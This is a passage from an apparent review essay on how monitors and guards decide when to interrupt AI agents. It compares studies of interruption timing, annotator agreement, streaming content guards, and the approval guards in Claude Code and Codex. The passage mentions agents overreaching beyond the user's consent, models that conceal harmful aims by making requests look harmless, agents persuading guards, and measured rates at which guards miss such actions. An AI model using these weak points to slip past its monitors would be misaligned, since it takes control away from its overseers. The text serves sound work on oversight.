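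The effect of interruptions also depends on the acting model. With the monitor's raw estimates, GLM was interrupted 2.50 times per task and MiniMax 2.78 times. Undoing steps left GLM's HotPotQA score at 70.3%, while MiniMax's dropped from 64% to 38%. The number of interruptions can't explain such a large difference, so the two models must have reacted differently to them. Stronger models may also need interruption less. On the banking tasks, AgentTether's interruptions added 12 points for Qwen3.7-max but fewer than 5 for GPT-5.4, which followed the initial guidance more reliably.

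Vasudev and colleagues report separate values of *r* and *d* for each model, but these are too inconsistent to show how much the acting model matters. For example, their pooled counts for GLM on HotPotQA and GAIA are 58 recoveries and only 13 disruptions. That would be a large gain, yet GLM improved on neither benchmark.

The tests of message content are the clearest evidence, because they change the advice while keeping the tasks and the acting model the same. They show that poor advice can remove most of the benefit of interrupting. Nobody has tested Sentry or AgentTether on MiniMax, the model that reacted worst, so it is unknown whether good advice would have helped it. Sentry helped even though the same small model did the task, detected failures and wrote the advice. A monitor therefore does not have to be more capable than the model it corrects, at least on tasks where that model fails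 most of the time.

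## How people and models choose the moment to step in

Tests of Sentry showed that even good advice from a monitor can do harm when the acting model needs no help. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo and colleagues measured how often models give unneeded advice when they choose the moment themselves.

### A teacher with one chance to interrupt

In their benchmark, a small "student" model, Qwen2.5-7B, is monitored by a "teacher", one of four larger models. The student first solves a problem alone and writes out its reasoning. The teacher has the correct solution and reads the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it can wait for the next one or send the only message it is allowed. If it sends the message, the student drops what it wrote after that point and continues with the message in view.

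Across 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, the teachers interrupted 90% of attempts, on average 18% of the way through. In a second condition, the teachers saw the whole attempt and whether its answer was right before deciding where, if anywhere, to step in. They interrupted 54% of attempts, on average 56% of the way through.

Many of the early interruptions were not reactions to mistakes. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have ended in a right answer, and GPT-OSS-120B interrupted all of them, often after a single piece of the attempt. One puzzle changes the word BEETROOT into YOURSELF a letter at a time and asks what advice this gives. The answer is "be true to yourself", which sounds like "beetroot to yourself". The student had written only that the sequence starts with "BEETRO" when GPT-5.2 told it to read the first and last words aloud and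 explained what it would hear.

Some of this may come from asking the teacher again after each piece of an attempt. A typical attempt had about 20 pieces, so a teacher with a 10% chance of stepping in at each one would interrupt 88% of attempts. But GPT-5.2 usually stepped in at the very start, seemingly whatever the student had written. When the researchers showed it debugging attempts 300 characters at a time, it interrupted after 302 characters on average, and telling it to intervene only if truly necessary made almost no difference. A teacher with the solution always has something useful to say, and the task didn't penalize interrupting.

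Gemini 3 Flash was more selective in mathematics, where it interrupted 37% of all attempts and only 13% of those that would have succeeded. In debugging, it still interrupted 74% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Models therefore don't always interrupt too readily. All four teachers predate the current generation of models.

Of the interruptions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. After allowing for the attempts that the teachers left alone, *r* (the share of failures that interruption fixes) is about 40% and *d* (the share of successes it spoils) is about 11%, so the break-even failure rate is about 22%. The student failed 57% of the problems on its own, well above that rate, so even indiscriminate interruption helped overall. A monitor without the correct solution would probably fix fewer failures.

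When the teachers had full information, only 1.2% of interruptions turned a right answer into a wrong one. They knew which attempts had succeeded and left nearly all of those alone. A real-time monitor never has that knowledge, so 1.2% is closer to the lowest rate it could achieve than to a realistic target.

### People wait longer and reveal less

Teo and colleagues also had 50 people act as the teacher. Each person worked on six of 30 brain teasers, with the solution in view, and pressed a key to reveal more of the student's reasoning. Half could step in as they read, and the other half decided only after reading the whole attempt. The table compares these people with the models on the same 30 puzzles.

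| | People, reading piece by piece | Models, reading piece by piece | People, whole attempt | Models, whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts interrupted | 74% | 94% | 79% | 71% |
| Average position of the interruption | 74% | 24% | 63% | 57% |
| Interrupted when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% | 40% | 0% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5% | 14% | 7% | 10% |

People behaved much the same whether or not they knew the result of an attempt, while the models became far more selective when they knew it. People also interrupted some attempts they knew had succeeded. A third of those messages praised or confirmed the student's answer, and others pointed out a faulty step in the work leading to it. The models never sent a message just to confirm good work.

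The models' messages often contained enough of the solution that the student did not need to reason further. In debugging, the net gain from interrupting rose from 17 to 24 percentage points when the student had to answer immediately. In mathematics, where the student still had reasoning to do, answering immediately reduced the gain.

This doesn't prove that people chose better moments, because the comparison covers when people and models stepped in and what they wrote, but not whose messages helped the student more. People also had a reason to wait that the models lacked, since pressing a key to wait was easier than writing a message. About half of the people had no teaching experience, though their behavior was not detectably different from that of the others.

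### Help that did not carry over

The researchers then gave the student a new problem that required the same skill, with the earlier problem, the teacher's message and the corrected work in its context. Its accuracy was 2 points lower in mathematics, 4 points lower in debugging and 4 points higher in brain teasers than when it solved the new problem without this context. None of these differences was statistically significant. Showing the student its own unaided attempt at the earlier problem didn't help either.

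The result shows that the messages taught the student little it could reuse, perhaps because they were so specific to one problem. It is weak evidence about whether help makes a student dependent. A dependent student would do worse alone after a period of help than if it had never been helped, and this student did about equally well. It also had little chance to become dependent, because its parameters never changed and it received only one message, immediately before one related problem. A human learner who gets the answer after the first sentence of every attempt could lose the habit of trying, but this experiment cannot test that.

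When an acting model only has to finish its task, the practical drawback of a correction that doesn't carry over is that the monitor has to make it again the next time.

### Three annotators and one run

If people are more patient than models, a developer might train a monitor to step in where people would. That works only if different people choose roughly the same moments. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three annotators to mark where they would interrupt a coding agent. In the 56-action run, Claude struggled for a long time before fixing a bug in an astronomy library. The annotators worked separately and followed the same written rubric, under which intervention should be the exception. At each action, they could tell the agent to pause, reflect on alternatives, or clarify what it was unsure about.

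They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action drew a flag from all three, and only six drew flags from two.

A simple percentage hides how poor this agreement is. The first two annotators gave the same verdict on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%, but mainly because both left most actions alone. If they had placed their 8 and 6 flags at random, they would still have agreed on about 78%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

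kappa = (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The other two pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.09 and −0.18, the second worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to all three annotators at once, but counts disagreements. Comparing each of the three pairs of annotators on 56 actions gives 168 comparisons, and the annotators disagreed in 46 of them (27.4%). Placing the same 29 flags at random would produce disagreement in about 28.7% of comparisons. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the first rate to the second, or about 0.05. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions from a set of labels.

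The annotators also disagreed about what kind of interruption the agent needed. Alpha was 0.23 for "reflect" and below zero for "clarify", and one annotator never used "pause". One of the three annotators had at first marked 53 of the 56 actions "clarify", so Modgil discarded those labels and explained the task again. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the instructions.

These results all come from one run, and moving a few flags would change alpha considerably. If the third annotator had moved three flags to the three actions that the other two both marked, alpha would have been about 0.30. Alpha also counts two people as disagreeing when they flag neighboring actions in the same long struggle, although either interruption might have helped equally. And since the agent eventually fixed the bug, it may not have needed help at any of the moments the 29 flags marked.

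Modgil gave the same run and rubric to model judges. GPT-5.4-mini never called for an interruption. GPT-5.4 almost never did when it saw only the three preceding thoughts, but when it saw the whole run so far, it asked the agent to reflect at 32% of actions. The main annotator had asked for reflection at only five actions. Modgil scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of a judge's alarms that matched the annotator's flags with the share of those flags the judge caught. A perfect score is 1. The best score in the paper's table is 0.22, although the abstract gives a range of 0.17 to 0.40. The scores are also unstable. Claude raised 6 alarms in one test and 13 when Modgil repeated it with the same settings.

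GPT-5.4-mini stayed silent, the opposite of what Teo and colleagues saw in their teachers. Unlike Modgil's judges, the teachers had the correct solution, which is at least one important difference between the two tasks. How readily a model interrupts in one setting is a poor guide to how readily it will interrupt in another.

### A frustration score that could only rise

Modgil also tested a program that models an agent's emotions from its actions. Its frustration score rises with signs of trouble and is supposed to fade with time. An alarm sounds whenever the score is at least 0.7 out of 1. In all five runs tested, the score rose to its maximum and stayed high, so the alarm sounded on 39% to 80% of actions. Modgil originally concluded that agents show no sign of recovering under sustained difficulty.

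An erratum withdraws that explanation. The program received a gap of zero seconds between actions, so the score never had time to fade, and none of the eight rules that fed the score could lower it. The score would therefore have shown no recovery however the agents behaved. The annotators' labels did not depend on this score, so the agreement results are unaffected.

*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026), a follow-up, repeats the test on 20 runs with different gaps between actions. With gaps of a second or less, the alarm sounded almost constantly after it first went off. With gaps of a minute, the score reached the threshold in only one run, and with longer gaps it never did. The same monitor watching the same behavior can therefore be useless because its alarm sounds too often or too rarely, depending on how fast the agent works. Counting evidence per action instead of per second removes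 this problem.

An alarm that sounds only when the score first crosses the threshold sounded much less often, at most three times per run. But the revised alarms still did not match the annotators' timing. Only two of nine fell on an action that at least two people had flagged, and both came from a version that sounded almost continuously. The follow-up adds no newly annotated runs, and Modgil says wider annotation is pending.

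### When people agree

Larger studies find better agreement, but on easier or different questions. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students labeled 156 short scenarios in which an agent is about to act for a user. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.54 on whether the agent should go ahead or hold back, and 0.44 on whether it should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Both values are far above Modgil's 0.05 but below the usual standard. Each scenario presented a single proposed action, so the students did not have to pick a moment from a long run.

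Agreement can be nearly perfect when the task has a clear right answer. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. Human annotators checked the results of a fixed rule for when to intervene, and kappas ranged from 0.90 to 0.97.

Hindsight also helps people agree on where a run went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked back over failed runs and marked the critical error. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on the τ²-Bench benchmark but 0.67 on longer coding runs. The 0.67 excludes 24 of the 110 coding runs. In most or all of those 24, no two annotators chose the same step, so agreement across the full set would be lower. People seem to find it hard to agree on the type of intervention even when its place is fixed. When two annotators sorted 120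 interventions by type for *Why2Speak* (2026), their kappa was only 0.23 after the researchers excluded items marked "none".

Some disagreement may reflect what people want from an agent rather than careless labeling. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as each supervised a web agent on 20 tasks. People intervened to correct errors and to enforce preferences they had not stated, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some almost never stepped in, some waited until late and finished the task themselves, and others stepped in earlier and soon handed control back, so no single set of labels could be right for all of them.

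### Scoring the result instead of the moment

If careful people choose different moments to step in, a monitor's agreement with one annotator mostly measures how much it resembles that annotator. Pochampally wrote a simple rule, after seeing the scenarios, to show that a high agreement score can be misleading. The rule looked for risky words and for phrases suggesting missing information, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the agent could undo a deletion.

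A more direct test is whether intervening at the chosen moment improves the result. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent many times from points within each of 47 failed runs. The share of restarts that succeeded shows how likely the agent was to succeed from each point. If that share drops after a step, the step did damage, even if it looked harmless.

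The researchers then had four OpenAI models read the failed runs and mark the first mistake in each. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step where it fell most. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, which suggests that newer models, too, see errors where no help is needed. A human annotator marked a mistake in only one of those ten. But in the failed runs, the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human-marked steps that the researchers tested.

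In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chances of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss. Three annotators asked to find the right moment to step in during such a run could easily choose three different, defensible steps.

The difference matters when a controller uses the labels to decide when to restart the agent. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting when a fresh attempt had measurably better prospects than continuing would raise expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a judge marked the run would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because some of the restarted runs were going to succeed. In 240 real restarts at the moments chosen by measurement, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

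This method needed about 331 continuations for each failed run, so it is practical only for evaluating monitors, not for operating them. Running the same tasks with and without the monitor is a test that takes less compute. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, did this with HiSentinel, a small model that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. They trained it on examples that GPT-5.5 had labeled after seeing what happened next. Even with that information, GPT-5.5 proposed many interventions that weren't needed. Human reviewers rejected a quarter of the 2,252, often because the agent was already fixing the problem.

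With HiSentinel monitoring it, the agent solved 22 of 50 coding tasks, up from 15 alone. It solved eight that it had failed alone and failed one that it had solved. If the monitor had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Another monitor, which commented every five steps, intervened more often, but with it the agent gained one task and lost six. Of HiSentinel's 242 individual interventions, 109 were rated beneficial and 27 harmful, though an intervention can look helpful or harmful without changing whether the task succeeds.

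Outcomes are also an imperfect measure. An agent can succeed by luck after bad advice, so a fair test needs many tasks or repeated runs. A coding test also covers only what it checks, so it would pass an agent that fixed the bug but deleted a user's photographs. If people can label a clear point where harm begins, developers can score a monitor's timing against it. People still have to judge what the user would have wanted, because no test can determine that. Modgil suggests collecting labels from many annotators and keeping a record of how their opinions varied. A monitor could then respond differently to an action that nine in ten people would stop than to one that divides them evenly.

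## Guards that can halt output or block an action

A guard is a monitor that can halt output or block an action. Chat products usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. Having a guard check the complete answer first makes the user wait, but if it checks only at the end of an answer already on screen, the user may have read the harmful part. A streaming guard reads the text as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Harmful text is a useful test of a monitor's timing because people can often mark where it starts.

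### Three ways to read an unfinished answer

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard called the Streaming Content Monitor. After each new token, the guard uses the request and the text so far to estimate the probability that the response is harmful. It labels the token harmful if the estimate is above a set threshold, and ends the response once it has labelled *k* tokens harmful.

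A higher *k* makes the guard wait longer before stopping a response. As Li and colleagues raised *k*, the share of stopped responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful responses that the guard stopped fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low *k* for a children's product and a higher one for customer service, where needless stops annoy people.

A guard trained only on complete answers does badly on unfinished ones. When researchers ran such a guard after every token, it stopped 37% of harmless responses. A guard of the same size that they trained for partial text stopped 2.3% of them and caught harmful responses after reading 18% of the text on average.

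*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the acting model's output at the end of each sentence. The system holds back each new sentence while the guard reads everything written so far and the acting model writes the next one. If the guard finds no problem, the system shows the held sentence to the user, who stays about one sentence behind the model.

Checking each chunk while the model writes the next avoids most of the delay. A check took 36 milliseconds on average, and the average test response had 16 sentence-like chunks of about ten tokens each. Pausing after every chunk would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. But a model that writes 160 tokens per second needs 62.5 milliseconds for ten tokens, so each check finishes before the next chunk does, and only the last check adds any delay. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes chunks faster than the guard can check them, and the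 added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures come from a simulation and leave out the wait for the first sentence, which is half a second at 20 tokens per second.

The third design forecasts where the text is heading. For *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) cut responses off at various points and had four models write four continuations from each. Another model scored the 16 finished texts for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of those scores is the risk at that point:

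risk = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₆) / 16

Their guard, StreamGuard, is trained to predict this average from the unfinished text, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when it runs. It stops a response after two risky predictions in a row. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

### A harmless sentence that starts badly

Suppose a user asks how to close a frozen program, and the model answers, "Kill the parent process, and its children will usually stop too." A process is a running program, and its children are the programs it has started. The words "Kill the parent" look violent on their own but are harmless when followed by "process."

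A guard that stops at the first harmful token might cut the answer off after "Kill". With *k* = 2, it might stop after "parent". With *k* = 3, the answer can continue if the guard uses the word "process" to classify "children" as harmless too. But the two earlier tokens still count, and nothing later in the text can lower the count. In a long guide to managing programs, one more ambiguous word would end the answer.

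SentGuard would read the whole sentence before deciding, so it would probably let this one through. It would have more trouble with "Kill the children first. Otherwise the parent process will restart them." After the first sentence, only the user's question shows that the subject is software.

A forecasting guard estimates risk from how a partial answer usually continues. If 15 of 16 continuations of "Kill the parent" were about software and one was violent, the average risk would be about 0.06, and the guard would let the model continue writing.

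Existing guards sometimes block harmless text. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a guard cutting off a text on preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". They tested streaming guards on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests. A small guard from the Qwen family wrongly blocked 28% of them on average, and a larger one blocked 11%.

Their remedy is a second check. When the fast guard flags a token, the system waits briefly while a slower version of the same model predicts how the text will continue and reasons about whether it is safe. The system blocks the answer only if both versions judge it unsafe. Adding this check to their improved version of the small guard cut wrongful blocks from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

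### Scoring the moment of the cut

Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Both figures are averages over five test sets, across which the false-alarm rate ranged from about 4% to 15%. A general model may do this job poorly. GPT-5.5, without special training, caught 31% of unsafe responses within two sentences on the researchers' own test set, compared with 90% for SentGuard. GPT-5.5 also wrongly flagged about 25% and 29% of safe responses on two other sets.

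This way of scoring counts sentences from the start of the response, regardless of where the harm begins, so a guard that fires in the first sentence gets full credit even if the harm starts in the fifth. Only the false-alarm rate on safe responses shows whether a guard is firing at everything.

Kavumba and colleagues measured how promptly guards fire on 813 harmful responses, each annotated with the sentence where the harm starts. A guard was on time if it fired by the end of that sentence, late if it fired afterwards, and missed the harm if it never fired. StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of the responses and late for 2.5%, and it missed 4.9%. The strongest comparable guard, from the Qwen family, was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. The researchers could not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which also judge partial answers, because Anthropic has not released them.

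However, the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of these responses, so the test mostly measures whether a guard triggers in the first sentence. It can't show whether the guard would have waited through ten harmless sentences before triggering on a harmful one.

In the same study, earlier stopping came with more false alarms. When the researchers trained StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it stopped on time in 95.1% of cases, but its false alarm rate on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the least harmful continuation reduced false alarms to 4.1% and on-time stops to 82.5%.

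In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked whether guards fire too early. They had people mark the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 responses and took the first marked token as the start of the harm. The Streaming Content Monitor and a Qwen guard both fired near the beginning of responses much more often than the harm began there. Fang and colleagues think these guards react to single words instead of the meaning of the text.

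A guard that stops a harmful response before the harm is explicit may be correctly predicting the harm, or it may be reacting to single words. To tell which, researchers need harmless texts with similar openings. The false alarms that Wang and colleagues found suggest that single words are at least part of the explanation. Li and colleagues' training method may also contribute. They had a language model find the harmful sentences and then labeled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful, including words that come before the harm is clear.

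Fang and colleagues' own guard, which reads signals inside an existing safety model, matched the human timing more closely. But they compared the overall spread of stopping points, which a guard could match while stopping some responses too early and others too late. They had also chosen responses in which the harm was easy to locate.

A guard's results on one set of texts may not carry over to another. The largest version of Li and colleagues' guard had an F1 score of 97 for harmful responses on the test set they built, but it averaged 74.5 on three other sets of responses that Fang and colleagues used.

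These test sets also contain far more harmful text than ordinary use does. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, SentGuard's average rates would produce about 74 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones per 1,000 responses, so only about one alarm in 80 would be right. Ordinary conversations probably contain fewer borderline cases than the tests, which would reduce false alarms, but we can't tell from the tests by how much.

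The responses are also short, with SentGuard's averaging 160 tokens, about one long paragraph. If each sentence had the same independent chance of triggering a false alarm, the guard would wrongly stop about half of safe responses that were ten times as long.

A bigger limitation is that these tests cover harm that is visible in the text and belongs to a known category, such as violence. An agent may work for hours on ordinary commands and then issue one that is harmful only because the user never agreed to it. Tests on single paragraphs cannot show whether a guard would connect that command with an instruction the user gave three hours earlier.

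### Timing the interruption of an agent

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores monitors on whole agent runs. It marks up to three points in each unsafe run. The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible. The boundary is the step that breaks a rule. The last preventable step is the latest point when an interruption can still prevent the harm.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a sales summary to colleagues. At step 3 the agent opens a file that also contains customers' home addresses, which it is allowed to do. At step 5 it attaches the whole file to a draft addressed to someone outside the company, and at step 8 it sends the message. The signal is step 5, and step 8 is both the boundary and the last preventable step. A monitor that stopped the agent at step 3 would block permitted work. The boundary can also come before the last preventable step, as when the agent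 schedules a forbidden message to go out an hour later.

Before each action, the StepSafe monitor chooses whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. During training, its score for each choice depends on the stage of the run.

| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
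| At the boundary, if harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

When the monitor repeatedly raises the same kind of false alarm, it writes a rule explaining why such actions are harmless. The system keeps the rule only if it would have cleared at least half of the false alarms tested and none of the known violations of the same kind. Adding this feedback raised the share of safe runs that the monitor left alone from 77.1% to 80.0%.

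The next table compares StepSafe with other monitors on five sets of agent runs. An unsafe run counts as a miss if the monitor had not intervened by the last preventable step.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
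| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6% | 51.3% |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent missed the fewest unsafe runs, but they interrupted most of the safe ones. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which were built to recognize harmful text, missed about half to three quarters of the unsafe runs. Many violations by agents look harmless as text, so a good score on chat answers is weak evidence that a guard will work well with agents.

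In a stricter test, Gu and colleagues paired 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognizing a risky subject. The smaller StepSafe model judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs and flagged both in 16.5%.

The smaller model first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs and one step earlier in 29.4%, and the researchers count both as timely. It intervened two or more steps early in 19.5% of runs, and too late or never in 21.3%. A monitor that aims for the last preventable step interrupts less permitted work, but if it acts one step late, the message has already been sent.

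The marked steps are also uncertain. Gu and colleagues used a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to annotate the training runs. As evidence that the harm steps in the test runs are accurate, they report a 0.98 correlation between a score based on those steps and one based only on whether each run was safe. But both scores include the same false-alarm rate and differ only when a monitor first steps in after the harm step, so they would agree closely even if many of the steps were somewhat misplaced.

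StepSafe and its rivals also judged recordings. An interruption ended the test, so the results do not show whether the agent would have finished the task safely afterward. The results also provide no equivalent of *r* or *d*.

### Approval guards in coding agents

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many actions never reach the guard. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review and reverse edits with version control. Anthropic checks most riskier actions in two stages. The first stage gives a one-token verdict and leans toward blocking, and the second reasons about the actions the first flags.

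The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, which is only about five more missed actions in the company's small test set. The second check in FreoStream added almost no misses. A likely reason for the difference is that the guard in Claude Code has a harder task, since it must determine whether the user agreed to the action as well as whether the action is dangerous.

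The guard receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the guard to approve an action, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Including both made the guard worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. Without them, though, it can't determine whether the agent looked up the number of a job it is trying to cancel or invented it. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

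OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit permitted files but normally cannot access the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The acting model found a safer route after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

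Seven denials in 720 is about 1%, but some of the denials may have been correct, so this isn't a false-alarm rate. The 1% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the sandbox had already handled most routine actions. The OpenAI reviewer missed 9.7% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, though invented cases may be easier to recognize than real ones. Anthropic's guard missed 5.7% of invented data leaks and 17% of real cases of overreaching, but these are different kinds of error.

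Neither company states in its account how many seconds a check adds. Anthropic limits the delay by having most actions pass after a single token, and OpenAI runs its reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking, at low reasoning effort. Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted, so a faster reviewer may be less accurate.

Some decisions still go to a person. Codex stops a run after repeated denials. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, users must also approve access to individual apps when the agent operates their computer. Claude Code never lets its guard approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants that has to change modes or run the command personally. Anthropic also advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

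At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the guard is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the guard. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

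Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's guard with simulated attacks and recommended changes. Anthropic then strengthened the guard, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

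*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, summarizes a stress test with much less favorable results. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Claude Code let through 115 of 142 forbidden actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (20%). Ordinary work rarely has so many traps, so these rates don't estimate everyday performance. But they fit Anthropic's own finding that the guard's main weakness is judging what the user has agreed to.

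### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

A model that conceals harmful aims is harder for a guard to catch than one that misunderstands a request and does not try to hide its mistake. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against the first kind of model, which might make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. Anthropic tuned its guard mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes.

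METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that the claim is correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. They call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

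The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is an informed judgment, not a test of any guard. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but METR says the company made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats monitoring after the fact separately from systems that block actions, and a weakness in one does not necessarily mean a weakness in the other.

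A guard can also fail because it doesn't cover what its developer thinks it covers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. Miss rates from tests don't include such failures, because the guard is always switched on during a test.

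## Which lessons from therapy supervision hold for AI models

Most advice about supervising therapists depends on some fact about therapy. Supervisors keep their messages short, for example, because the therapist has to read them while a client is talking. The same advice makes sense for a monitor only if something similar is true of the acting model.

### Timing

A therapy session continues while the supervisor thinks, and if the therapist leaves the room to consult, the client has to wait. Haley's rule that supervisors should interrupt only when essential makes sense under these conditions, because even a correct interruption disrupts the session.

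A monitor can often pause an acting model with almost no effect on the work, because the model continues from the same text whether the pause lasts a second or a day. The monitor can therefore stop a run, look more closely and, if it finds nothing wrong, let the run continue unchanged. The slower second checks in Claude Code and FreoStream use such pauses. Haley's rule is too strict for these pauses, but it still makes sense for messages, which stay in the acting model's context.

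Developers can also copy a run and try a correction on the copy, as Ji and colleagues did to test Sentry's advice. A therapy supervisor can't replay a session to find out whether the client would have been better off without a message. Using copies during real work, however, would mean continuing the run at least one extra time for each correction, and a single continuation is weak evidence because runs vary by chance.

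These advantages disappear once the agent has acted on something outside the monitor's control. Vasudev and colleagues could undo steps in ALFWorld because it is a deterministic simulation, so loading a saved state restores everything. In real work, a colleague may already have acted on an agent's email, and loading a saved state can't reverse that. Pausing the agent also makes a user who is waiting for the answer wait longer.

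A drone in flight is more like a therapy session, since it keeps moving while its controller decides what to do. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a safety filter, a program that checks each command before the drone carries it out. The filter simulates the drone's motion several steps ahead to check whether a safe path would still exist after the command. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safe command closest to the original.

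This gives a precise rule for timing, which is to intervene only when the drone's next action would remove the last safe way out, and then to change as little as possible. Applying the rule requires a model of how the drone moves and a limit on how wrong that model can be, but a coding agent's monitor has no comparable model of what a user's colleagues or customers will do next.

Therapy supervisors also agree with trainees beforehand on how the trainee will get help, and Montalvo's rules let a trainee step out to ask for it. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) presents Caddie, a method that gives an acting model a similar option. Caddie trains a critic to read the run so far and add written advice. The acting model can call the critic as a tool, or the critic can step in on a schedule set by the developer. Caddie trains the critic on the results of the acting model's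 own continuations, so the critic should learn which advice works for that model.

Asking for help works only if the trainee or model can tell that help is needed. For most of its run, the coding agent that built a website in the wrong folder would have had no reason to call a critic. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not reliably predict failure. Letting a model ask for help is therefore useful alongside a monitor, but a poor replacement for one.

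### Dependence

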